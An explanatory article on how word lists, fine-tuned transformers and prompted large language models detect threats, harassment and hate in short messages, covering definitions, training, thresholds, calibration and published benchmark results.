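# Transformer classifiers for abusive short messages, and how well they withstand evasion

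## What an abusive message filter has to decide

An abusive message filter checks short written messages for threats, harassment and hate, and blocks or flags those it detects. Social networks, forums and online games run such filters on chat and comments, and a bank can run one on the few words a customer types alongside a payment. Older filters search for forbidden words. Many newer ones use a transformer, a neural network that represents each piece of a text in relation to all the others, which developers train on messages that people have labelled abusive or harmless. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) cites a 2017 survey in which more than 40% of US adults had experienced online harassment. It is hard to establish how well the filters work, partly because some senders misspell or rephrase messages to evade them, and partly because people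 disagree about what counts as abuse.

### Abuse and its kinds

An abusive message threatens, harasses, degrades or intimidates its recipient or a group. Researchers differ on how broadly to define abuse. Kiritchenko and colleagues include any language that "could offend, demean, or marginalize another person", and they count plain profanity as abuse. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), in *Tackling Online Abuse*, require an intention to denigrate or offend a particular person or group. "This bloody bus is late again" might be abusive under the first definition but is not under the second. The narrower definition suits a filter meant to protect recipients.

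A threat is a statement that harm will come. British criminal law applies a stricter test. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the message must convey a threat of death or serious harm, such as grievous injury, rape or serious financial loss, and the sender must have intended a reader to fear that someone would carry it out, or have been reckless about whether a reader would fear this. "I'm going to wreck your bike" is abusive and a threat in everyday English, but it probably doesn't meet the Act's test.

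Harassment depends on repetition as well as content. The *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, which covers England and Wales, counts causing alarm or distress as harassment, and requires conduct on at least two occasions when there is a single victim. One message saying "Call me" is harmless, but forty copies sent in one evening to somebody who has asked the sender to stop are harassment. A filter that examines one message at a time cannot detect this.

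Hate speech is abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group. International human rights law has no universal definition of it. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. It excludes remarks about states, religious leaders and tenets of faith. Under this definition, "Catholics make bad neighbours, don't rent to them" is hate speech even though it contains no rude words, while "the bishop talks nonsense" is not.

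Toxicity is a looser term. It became common largely through Perspective, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will shut down after 31 December 2026. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. "Shut up, you clown" is toxic but is neither a threat nor hate speech. "I know which school your daughter goes to" is polite but can be a threat. "Catholics on this street should sleep lightly tonight" is both a threat and hate speech. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that some treated its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech without acknowledging the difference.

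Labels in research datasets are also inconsistent. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) describes one dataset in which "hate speech" covers only threats and incitement to violence, while humiliation and insults are labelled "offensive language", and several others in which all of these are labelled hate speech. Two filters with the same reported success at finding hate speech may therefore have learned to find different things.

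Abuse in any of these categories can be explicit, using expletives, derogatory words or open threats, or implicit, using sarcasm, metaphor or ambiguous terms. Annotators agree much more often about explicit abuse. Mishra and colleagues report 93% agreement between annotators on a cyberbullying dataset in which most of the abuse was direct and explicit. In a dataset of racist and sexist tweets, 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism, which tends to be implicit.

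### What a single sentence leaves out

A short message gives a filter little information. Informal spelling is normal, much of the meaning may depend on the previous message, and the text seldom shows the sender's relationship to the recipient.

In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) measured how seeing the earlier conversation affects whether people judge a tweet abusive. Crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets, each with at least one earlier tweet in its thread, with the thread in view. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets alone. Workers judged 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. Where more than five tweets came before, the share judged abusive in context was 6%. One user seemed to be swearing and hanging up on somebody, but the thread showed that the user was joking along with a friend's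 plans for an awkward phone call.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues, by contrast, found that context changed more labels to toxic than to non-toxic. Two separate groups judged the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and only one group saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise on its own, but not as a reply to a comment calling somebody stupid.

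These results conflict less than they seem to. Many of the tweets looked abusive in isolation, but a good deal of that was friendly swearing, so there were many false alarms to correct using context. Only 4.4% of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic in isolation, which left few to correct, and thirteen changed labels are too few to estimate a rate reliably. In both datasets, some labels given to isolated messages are wrong, and most classifiers learn from labels assigned without context.

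A filter that scores only the text also misses the relationship between the two people. "See you at home tonight" is ordinary from a husband and frightening from a former partner whom a court has ordered to stay away. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, Perspective gives the same text the same score in both cases. *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of shared history with simulated conversations between friends, relatives and partners. The 91 annotators received either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic backstory for one of the characters. They found the same character's communication more problematic with the unsympathetic backstory, by about half a standard deviation over a whole conversation and about a quarter for a single turn.

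Giving a model the history does not necessarily fix the problem. When Shen and colleagues added the unsympathetic backstory, two of the three language models they tested (LLaMA-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old) agreed less with the annotators about which turns were problematic. The conversations were machine-written, so the size of the effect in real families is unknown.

### Word lists and their two errors

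A word list is a rule that blocks or flags any message containing a listed word, phrase or pattern. The program only compares strings of characters.

The best-known error of a word-list filter is blocking a harmless word that contains a listed one. In April 1996, the profanity filter of the internet provider AOL prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. Matching only whole words prevents this error, but it doesn't help when a harmless word is spelled the same as a listed one. In 2004, for example, school computers in Britain blocked emails advertising the pantomime *Dick Whittington*. Operators can add exceptions, but usually only after somebody has run into the problem.

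The opposite error is to miss a threat made of ordinary words. The message about the daughter's school would pass any workable list, because listing "school" or "daughter" would flag messages from many innocent parents. Kiritchenko and colleagues add that lists go out of date as users coin new expressions, and that they miss misspelled words. But lists need few resources, anyone can see why a message matched, and Mishra and colleagues note that they carry over well from one kind of text to another.

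How well a word list appears to work also depends on how much context the annotators saw. Menini and colleagues checked each tweet against a published list of profanities and measured how strongly a match was associated with the label "abusive", on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.77 when annotators had seen only the tweet and 0.39 when they had seen the thread. People judging an isolated message rely on swear words much as a list does, so a test built on their labels makes the list look more accurate than it is.

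### Scores, thresholds and four measures

A classifier is a trained model that gives each message a score for abuse, commonly between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every message that scores at or above it. A score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores of its Perspective classifier against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of messages, and that researchers often chose a different threshold for each study without reporting it. Discourse, a forum program that can use Perspective, lets operators adjust the threshold, and its documentation warns that friendly cursing easily crosses it on the standard model.

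Suppose that 1,000 messages arrive, of which 100 are abusive. The figures below are invented, and show one classifier at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Abusive, flagged | Abusive, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 35% | 95% | 0.51 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 64% | 80% | 0.71 | 5% |
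| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 | 87% | 60% | 0.71 | 1% |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 125 messages, of which 80 are abusive, so its precision is 64%. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 45 of 900. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so it is high only when both are high. Accuracy would be a poor guide, because a filter that flagged nothing would still classify 900 of the 1,000 messages correctly.

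Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts false alarms from 45 to 9 and doubles missed abuse from 20 to 40, but F1 stays the same. Two filters with the same F1 can therefore affect senders and recipients very differently. Precision also falls when abuse is rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, made this trade-off openly in January 2025. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on tuning the filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content", even though they would catch less bad material. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta's first report after the change showed that moderation mistakes had fallen by half, while violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook had increased. Both results are in the direction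 the table suggests. But Meta also loosened its hate speech rules at the time, so the higher threshold does not explain the whole change.

### Blocking, reviewing and warning

The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the system blocks it, every false positive stops an innocent sender's message or delays a payment, so an operator will want few false positives even if that means missing some abuse.

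Flagging messages for human review makes many more false alarms acceptable, because a reviewer can dismiss them and may be able to see the rest of the conversation. Reviewers' labour limits this approach. At a threshold of 0.2 in the table, they must read 275 messages to find 95 abusive ones. The reading also harms them, and Kiritchenko and colleagues cite high rates of burn-out, depression and post-traumatic stress among moderators. Unless the system holds the message back, the recipient may read it before the reviewer does.

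A false alarm does the least harm when the filter only warns the sender before the message goes out, because it causes no more than brief irritation. The warning may stop someone who is typing in anger, but it does little to stop a sender who means to frighten, since they can ignore it.

The line between blocking and review is shifting as companies automate review. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays accounts from Meta employees, first published in the *Guardian*, that AI systems replacing human moderators miss nuance and wrongly remove posts, particularly in languages other than English. Meta responds that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true if the systems make fewer mistakes overall but more on hard cases.

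### Noise, obfuscation and rewording

Much of the irregular spelling in short messages is accidental noise, such as typos, abbreviations and dialect. Obfuscation is a deliberate change to spelling, spacing or symbols that leaves the message readable to people. The misspelling in "you're an idoit" is probably a typo, while the full stops in "you're an i.d.i.o.t" are probably deliberate, but a filter can observe only the characters, not the writer's intention.

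The difference between typing errors and deliberate changes still matters for testing. Typing errors can fall on any word, and most don't affect the filter's decision. A sender trying to evade the filter alters the word that would give the message away, and can try again if that fails. A classifier may therefore cope well with random typing errors but badly with deliberate evasion.

Rewording keeps the abusive meaning but avoids the words or phrasing the filter has learned to recognise. "Some village is missing you" is roughly the same insult as "you're an idiot", but its words are inoffensive and correctly spelled. Normalisation, a step that tries to restore misspelled words before classification, has nothing to correct in such a message, so the filter has to recognise the insult from its meaning.

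## How a transformer is trained to flag abuse

A word list would miss the threat in "Watch your back tonight". To train a classifier to tell it apart from "I'll be back tonight", developers need labelled messages and a model that already represents English well enough to learn from them.

### Collecting messages

Abuse is rare in ordinary traffic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. That category includes pornography and graphic images as well as abuse. Even if all the unsafe posts were abusive, a developer would have to label about 185,000 posts to find 5,000 abusive examples.

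Researchers therefore often use keywords to search for candidates. Mishra and colleagues describe a collection of about 25,000 tweets gathered by searching for abusive words. Annotators labelled 5% of the tweets racist, 76% offensive but not racist, and 19% clean. Training data collected this way contains far more swearing than the messages the classifier will later check, and few examples of abuse without swearing. The search would probably have missed "Watch your back tonight", for example, because it contains no abusive words.

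A keyword search may miss many abusive messages. To build HateBERT, a version of the BERT transformer adapted to abusive language, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) collected 1.49 million messages from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. Only 17% of the messages contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms. Many of the others were surely harmless, but a search for those terms would have missed every abusive message among them.

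Majumdar and colleagues also searched for the 1,000 unflagged posts closest in meaning to posts that Bluesky had already flagged, and judged 35% of them unsafe. This method finds harmful posts much faster than random sampling, but it favours the kinds of post that the platform already catches.

### Labelling them

Annotators work from written guidelines. Jigsaw released large sets of comments for three public competitions, with guidelines that define four answers: "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". According to the documentation for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a classifier trained on these comments, each label combines the ratings of up to ten people. If seven of ten annotators called "Watch your back tonight" toxic, a developer could record it as toxic by majority vote, which discards the disagreement, or could keep the proportion and train the classifier towards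 a score of 0.7.

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The two people who labelled the Bluesky posts reached 0.81, and a third resolved their disagreements. But high agreement within one project does not mean that another project would assign the same labels. Mishra and colleagues report agreement of 0.84 for a dataset of racist and sexist tweets. A later dataset contains 2,876 of the same tweets, and agreement between the two datasets on those tweets was only 0.14.

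Some of this variation comes from the annotators themselves. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which people with a strong tendency to think badly of themselves labelled significantly more messages as harmful. Replacing people with a large language model (LLM), a general text-generating model, makes labels cheaper but introduces other biases. The paper also cites tests in which some older models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few messages abusive, while others trained with human feedback to be cautious, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. A classifier trained on such labels is likely to reproduce the bias.

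### Tokens and hidden words

Developers rarely train a transformer from scratch. They start with a general model such as BERT, which was built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). BERT receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. A common word is normally one token, while rare words and many misspelled ones are split into several. "Watch your back tonight" becomes four tokens, and the software adds a marker at each end.

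The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This vector is the sum of three others, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second passage of the input. Without the position vector, BERT could not distinguish "you threatened him" from "him threatened you".

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses text with no abuse labels. Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to predict them from the words on both sides. For "Watch your ... tonight", a well-trained model should assign a high probability to "back" or "step" and a low one to "Wednesday". To make such predictions across billions of words, the model has to learn a good deal of grammar and usage.

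Devlin and colleagues replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did this because the blank marker never appears in the later training on labelled messages, so a model that had only learned to fill in blanks would be poorly prepared for that training.

### Self-attention

Self-attention is the operation by which a transformer represents each token in the light of the others. BERT uses the form that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017:

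Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned numbers to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Three more tables, Q, K and V, hold these vectors, with one row per token. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The total is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

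The d in the formula is the length of a query or key. In the smaller BERT it is 64, so the model divides each total by √64, or 8. Without this step, the totals would tend to be so large that nearly all the weight would fall on one token. Softmax then raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1 in each row. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

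In an invented example that ignores the two markers, the scaled totals for "back" are 2 with "watch", 1 with "your", 1 with "back" itself and 0 with "tonight". Raising e to each power gives 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 13.83. The weights are therefore 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, so more than half of the new vector for "back" comes from "watch". The same word gets a different vector in "I'll be back tonight", which doesn't contain "watch", whereas a word list has no step that adjusts a word to its context.

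The smaller BERT has 12 layers, each of which performs the operation 12 times in parallel with different learned tables. It has about 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each token can draw on words to its left and right. In the first GPT model, a token could draw only on what came before it, so the vector for "watch" could not reflect the later word "back".

### From a vector to a score

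The marker at the start of the message passes through all the layers along with the words. Its final vector serves as a summary of the message, although Devlin and colleagues note that this vector is not a meaningful representation until the model has had further training on a particular task. To make a classifier, a developer adds one small output layer. It multiplies each number in the summary vector c by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total z into a score p between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

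z = w · c + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When the total, z, is 0, the score is 0.5. If z for "Watch your back tonight" is −1.39 when this further training starts, the message's score is 0.2. If training raises z to 2.2, the score rises to 0.9.

The training procedure needs a measure of how wrong a score is. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, also called log loss, where y is 1 for an abusive message and 0 for a harmless one:

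loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For an abusive message, only the first term remains, so a score of 0.2 gives a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, while a score of 0.9 gives about 0.11. For a harmless message, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 2.30. The loss grows without limit as the score approaches 0 for an abusive message or 1 for a harmless one.

In fine-tuning, the developer runs labelled messages through the model in small batches, computes the loss and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The slope of the loss with respect to the total z is p − y, the score minus the label. For an abusive message, the slope is −0.8 at a score of 0.2 and −0.1 at a score of 0.9, so the upward push on z is eight times as strong at the lower score.

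Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pretraining. On a set of standard language tasks, Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and went through the data three times. They report that anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce any result in their paper within a few hours on a single graphics processor.

### Rare abuse and several labels

If 5% of the training messages are abusive, the harmless ones dominate the total loss, and a classifier can reduce that loss considerably just by giving every message a low score. A common remedy is to multiply the loss on abusive messages by a class weight. A weight of 19 would give the two classes equal influence here, because there are 19 harmless messages for each abusive one.

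The weight also changes the meaning of the score. Suppose that 10% of messages with a certain wording are abusive. Without a weight, the score that minimises the expected loss is 0.10. With a weight of 19, it is (19 × 0.10) / (19 × 0.10 + 0.90), or about 0.68. The weighted classifier will catch more abuse at a threshold of 0.5, but its score of 0.68 does not mean a 68% chance that the message is abusive.

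To handle messages that belong to several categories at once, the developer gives each label its own weights and sigmoid in the output layer and adds up the losses. For "Watch your back tonight", the targets might be 1 for threat, 0 for insult and 0 for identity attack. "Catholics on this street should sleep lightly tonight" would have a target of 1 for both threat and identity attack. Each label is scored separately, so the scores need not add up to 1.

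### Detoxify and HateBERT

Detoxify is a family of toxicity classifiers that Laura Hanu and colleagues at the company Unitary released in 2020. It has three main models, one for each Jigsaw competition. The "original" model is a BERT fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments. The "unbiased" model uses RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook pretrained for much longer and without the task of judging whether one sentence followed another. This model was fine-tuned on the Civil Comments dataset and scores toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. The third model covers seven languages.

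Unitary developed its "unbiased" model in response to a fault in earlier toxicity classifiers. In 2017, Perspective gave "I am a gay black woman" a toxicity score of 87%, according to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* Words for such identities had appeared disproportionately in toxic comments in the training data, so the classifier associated the words themselves with toxicity. Unitary gave more weight to the toxicity labels of comments that mentioned an identity, and trained the model to predict the identity as a separate label. Unitary reports that this reduced the bias in scores for harmless sentences that mention identities.

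The classifier still depended on individual words. In Unitary's example, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.70%, while the same sentence without "stupid" scored 0.05%. In this case the classifier behaved much like a word list, but it can also respond to a demeaning statement that contains no rude word. "Women are not as smart as men" scored 91.41%.

Caselli and colleagues changed an earlier stage of training to make HateBERT. They continued the hidden-word exercise with a pretrained BERT, using about 1.48 million of the messages from banned Reddit communities. This took 18 days on one shared graphics processor and required no new labels. When they had each model complete a sentence beginning "Women are", the standard BERT's most likely word was "excluded", while HateBERT's three most likely words were all insults.

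HateBERT must be fine-tuned on labelled messages before it can classify them. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned it on three datasets. It clearly beat an ordinary BERT on two of them, but its lead on the third was smaller than the variation between runs. But when they fine-tuned both models on hate speech against women and migrants and tested them on broader kinds of abuse, HateBERT did worse than BERT. They also acknowledge a bias towards the language of one large community devoted to mocking fat people.

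### Thresholds and calibration

Developers normally hold back part of the labelled data from training. They use one portion of it to choose the threshold and another to estimate how well the finished system works, because a threshold performs better on the messages used to choose it than on new ones. A bank that wants to stop no more than one harmless payment in 1,000 can choose the lowest threshold that meets this limit on the first portion. It needs a lot of data, since even 10,000 harmless messages would produce only about ten false alarms at that rate.

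Each label can have its own threshold, so an operator might review threats at a score of 0.3 but insults only at 0.8. Researchers often use a single threshold for all labels. For example, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) counted a message as offensive if any of Detoxify's category scores exceeded 0.5. This makes results easier to compare but is little help to an operator choosing thresholds for a particular service.

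A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the messages with a score of 0.7 are abusive. Training with cross-entropy encourages calibration. In an example from Roitman (2026), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, the true probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a cautious 0.5 and 0.764 for an overconfident 0.9. In practice, large networks still tend to be overconfident, and class weights distort the scores further.

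Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful, since one that gave every message a score equal to the overall share of abuse would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell abusive messages from harmless ones. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, can also mislead when abuse is rare. It groups messages by score, measures the gap between the average score and the share of abuse in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 900 messages have an average score of 0.05 and 4% are abusive, while 100 have an average score of 0.80 and 60% are abusive. The error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, although the high scores, which matter most, are on average 20 percentage points too high.

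A developer can correct much of this by dividing z by a constant chosen to make the scores fit held-out data. The correction does not change how the messages rank by score, so it does not help the classifier separate abuse from harmless text. It may also fail on another service, where abuse may be rarer or take other forms.

### Labelling fewer messages

Labelling is slow and exposes annotators to abuse. Active learning reduces the labelling needed by using the current classifier to select which messages people label next. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated this with two existing datasets of Wikipedia comments and tweets, hiding each label until the classifier selected that message. They first trained a small transformer on 20 messages chosen partly by keyword. They then used it to score a pool of 20,000 messages, added the labels for the 50 it was least certain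 about, and retrained it. They repeated this cycle until they had 2,000 labels.

The classifier needed only 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the F1 it achieved after training on all 20,000. When 5% of the Wikipedia comments were abusive, it did better with at most 2,000 chosen labels (F1 of 0.86) than with the full set (0.81), probably because the chosen examples were more balanced. Selecting comments by uncertainty brought in a much larger share of abuse than random selection, which yields 19 harmless messages for each abusive one in such a pool.

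Pretraining accounts for part of the saving in labels, because the transformer also learned quickly from randomly chosen messages. Actively choosing which messages to label saved a further 100 to 150 labels on the Wikipedia comments when abuse was rare. In three of the six test conditions, a much simpler classifier without pretraining reached the same 90% mark with fewer labels than the transformer.

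Kirk and colleagues caution that most abuse in both datasets was explicit, which may be easier to learn from a few examples. The messages that are hard for a classifier may also take people longer to judge, so using 99% fewer labels may not reduce the work by as much. The process starts from keywords, so it may be slow to find threats like "Watch your back tonight", which the early classifier could confidently score as harmless and never select for labelling.

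### Giving an LLM the policy

An operator can also use an LLM as a classifier without training it on labelled messages. The operator writes a prompt that contains the rules and the message, and the model generates a verdict, sometimes with a reason. For "Watch your back tonight", the prompt might state that veiled threats of violence break the rules. It can also include moderators' past decisions to remove or allow similar messages.

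Majumdar and colleagues tested both kinds of guidance, written policy and past decisions, on Bluesky posts. They assembled Bluesky's policy into a text of about 3,000 words, with short definitions of each category, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best prompts with past decisions did about as well as the written policy, but they made the models that the researchers ran themselves more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for commercial models.

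Even without past decisions, an LLM costs much more to run than a fine-tuned classifier. Judging 4,000 posts with the full policy cost $49 with Google's Gemini 3.5 and $63 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, or 1.2 to 1.6 cents a post. At that rate, a service with a million messages a day would pay $12,000 to $16,000 daily. Single-sentence messages would cost less than these posts, many of which had images, but the policy still has to accompany each one. Roitman estimates that an LLM decision costs 40 to 400 times as much as one from a small specialised model, and takes 0.5 to 5 seconds instead of 10 to 70 milliseconds. These broad ranges come from a practical guide, and the gap depends heavily on the model and hardware. Cheaper LLMs narrow it, and *GMP* (2026), a set of moderation tests, reports that some mid-sized models came fairly close to the leading ones at a much lower price.

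The LLM's main advantage is that an operator can change the policy by editing text. With a fine-tuned classifier, the operator has to relabel examples and train again, although the active learning results suggest that a few hundred new labels may be enough for explicit abuse. The operator still has to test an edited prompt. When Majumdar and colleagues varied the amount of policy detail, 95% to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same, but where fewer than 3% of posts break the rules, changing 4% or 5% of decisions can greatly change which posts are flagged.

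A fine-tuned classifier with fixed parameters gives the same message essentially the same score every time. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, point out that an LLM may reach different verdicts on the same content with the same prompt, especially in borderline cases. Operators can reduce this variation by making the model always choose its most probable next token, as Majumdar and colleagues did. The verdict can still depend on the prompt's wording. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which the same model judged an implicitly abusive sentence harmful with one prompt and neutral with another. Repeatability also depends on who controls the model. Kath and colleagues note that scores from Perspective, a conventional classifier, changed significantly over time because the service changed.

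Setting a threshold is also harder for an LLM. A model can output "85% confident", but Roitman warns that such numbers are unreliable. An operator can instead run the same prompt repeatedly and count the verdicts, but estimating how often the model answers "abusive" takes about 97 runs to get within 10 percentage points, and 385 to get within 5. Some systems let the operator read the probability of the token "abusive" directly, which needs only one run. But pretraining optimises that probability for predicting text, so it needs checking against labelled messages like any other score.

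Several recent designs are meant to combine an editable policy with a stable score. Lu and colleagues at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu built a library of 40,000 labelled posts. Their system finds the 16 most similar to a new post, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, the new post goes to a person. Moderators change the policy by relabelling posts in the library, without retraining any model.

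Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, that accept written rules and past decisions but return a probability directly instead of generating text. Adding five similar past decisions improved Jev's choice of the correct rule by 5 to 22 percentage points across all three of their policy tests. On a set of tweets, adding similar past decisions made Laya worse at ranking offensive messages above harmless ones. Jev's confidence was useful for deciding what to send to human reviewers, but how useful varied between datasets. On Bluesky posts, it was at least 0.8 for 72% of decisions, and 94% of those were correct. On a test of Facebook's hate speech rules, only 36% of decisions reached that level, and 76% of those were correct.

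Operators can also combine both routes. Kath and colleagues describe systems in which a small classifier handles most messages and an LLM judges only the doubtful ones. This keeps the average cost and delay low, but the LLM can correct mistakes only in the messages it receives. If the small classifier gives "Watch your back tonight" a confident score of 0.02, the message reaches its recipient without the LLM checking it.

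## Word lists, trained classifiers and large language models on labelled test sets

Researchers usually measure a filter's error rate by training it on part of a labelled collection and testing it on the rest. A word list needs no training, but they can test it on the same messages. Most published evidence comes from such tests because anyone with the data can easily repeat them. Trained classifiers usually score higher than word lists, mainly because they miss less abuse. But test scores are often much higher than an operator would see in use.

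### Early word lists

Mishra and colleagues trace the field back to a system that Spertus built in 1997 for private messages to the owners of controversial websites. Spertus wrote 47 rules about wording, and a program learned from labelled messages how to combine them. The system caught 64% of the abusive messages in the test set and passed 98% of the others. But the whole collection held only 1,222 messages, of which about 90 were clearly abusive, so catching a few more or a few fewer would have changed the 64% noticeably. In 2010, Razavi and colleagues weighted each entry in a dictionary of insults by severity and reported 96% accuracy on 1,525 messages, compared with the 68% that a filter that flagged nothing would have scored.

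*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) provides a much larger test. Its roughly 25,000 tweets each matched a term in Hatebase, a list of hate speech terms that internet users had compiled. Annotators called most of the tweets offensive but not hateful. At least three people judged each tweet, and they unanimously called only 1.3% of the tweets hate speech. Judged by majority vote, the list had a precision of 5% for hate speech and about 81% for offensive language in general. Some entries, such as "bird" and "charlie", mostly matched harmless tweets. The test can't measure the list's recall because it included no tweets without a listed term.

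Davidson and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in these tweets, along with features such as sentiment and length. For hate speech it reached a precision of 44% and a recall of 61%. An operator using the list alone would have to read 20 matched tweets to find one hateful one. With the classifier, the operator would have to read only two or three, but would miss 39% of the hateful tweets. The classifier's overall F1 was much higher, at 0.90, because most of the tweets belonged to the easier "offensive" category. The hateful tweets it mistook for harmless tended to contain no slurs or swear words. One said that anybody who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States.

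### A list against BERT

Vargas, Góes and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection*, compared a more careful list with BERT on 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, half of them offensive. Their list has 1,000 words and expressions, each marked as offensive in every context or only in some. The Portuguese word for "useless", for example, can describe a person or a phone, so it counts half as much as a word that is always an insult. A simple classifier trained on labelled comments learned how to use the matches. The table compares its results for offensive comments with those of BERT and fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and short phrases.

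| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed expressions only | 94% | 73% | 0.82 | 4% |
| Listed expressions and all other words | 93% | 83% | 0.88 | 7% |
| fastText | 87% | 87% | 0.87 | 12% |
| BERT | 85% | 85% | 0.85 | 14% |

The list and BERT are only three points apart on F1, but they make different errors. Out of 1,000 offensive comments, the list would miss 270 and BERT 150. Out of 1,000 harmless ones, the list would flag 40 and BERT 140. False alarms matter more when offensive comments are rare. If only 3% of comments were offensive, the same error rates would give the list a precision of about 36% and BERT about 16%. Raising BERT's threshold would reduce its false alarms, but the published figures don't show how much it would also reduce recall.

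This comparison favours the list, because Vargas and colleagues drew its expressions from the same 7,000 comments they used for testing. The list was therefore bound to cover the comments' vocabulary well. A list written in advance, with no classifier to weigh the matches, would probably do worse.

More recent work also finds that transformers gain most in recall. *MISO-BR* (2026), a study of misogyny in Brazilian Portuguese, compared a transformer with older classifiers that use word frequencies. The best older classifier had 60% recall and 71% precision, while the transformer had 82% recall and 84% precision.

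The size of the advantage depends on the messages. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), a classifier based on weighted word counts reached 89.7% accuracy on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum where much of the hate is explicit. The best model, the open LLM gpt-oss-20b, reached 93.2%. On a harder dataset, the two models scored 65.5% and 75.7%, so accuracy differed far more between the datasets than between the models.

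### Fine-tuned models and prompted LLMs

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, tested how well fine-tuned models carry over from one hate speech dataset to another. They trained each model on one of three datasets, then tested it on held-out messages from that dataset and on four other test sets, including HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose particular mistakes.

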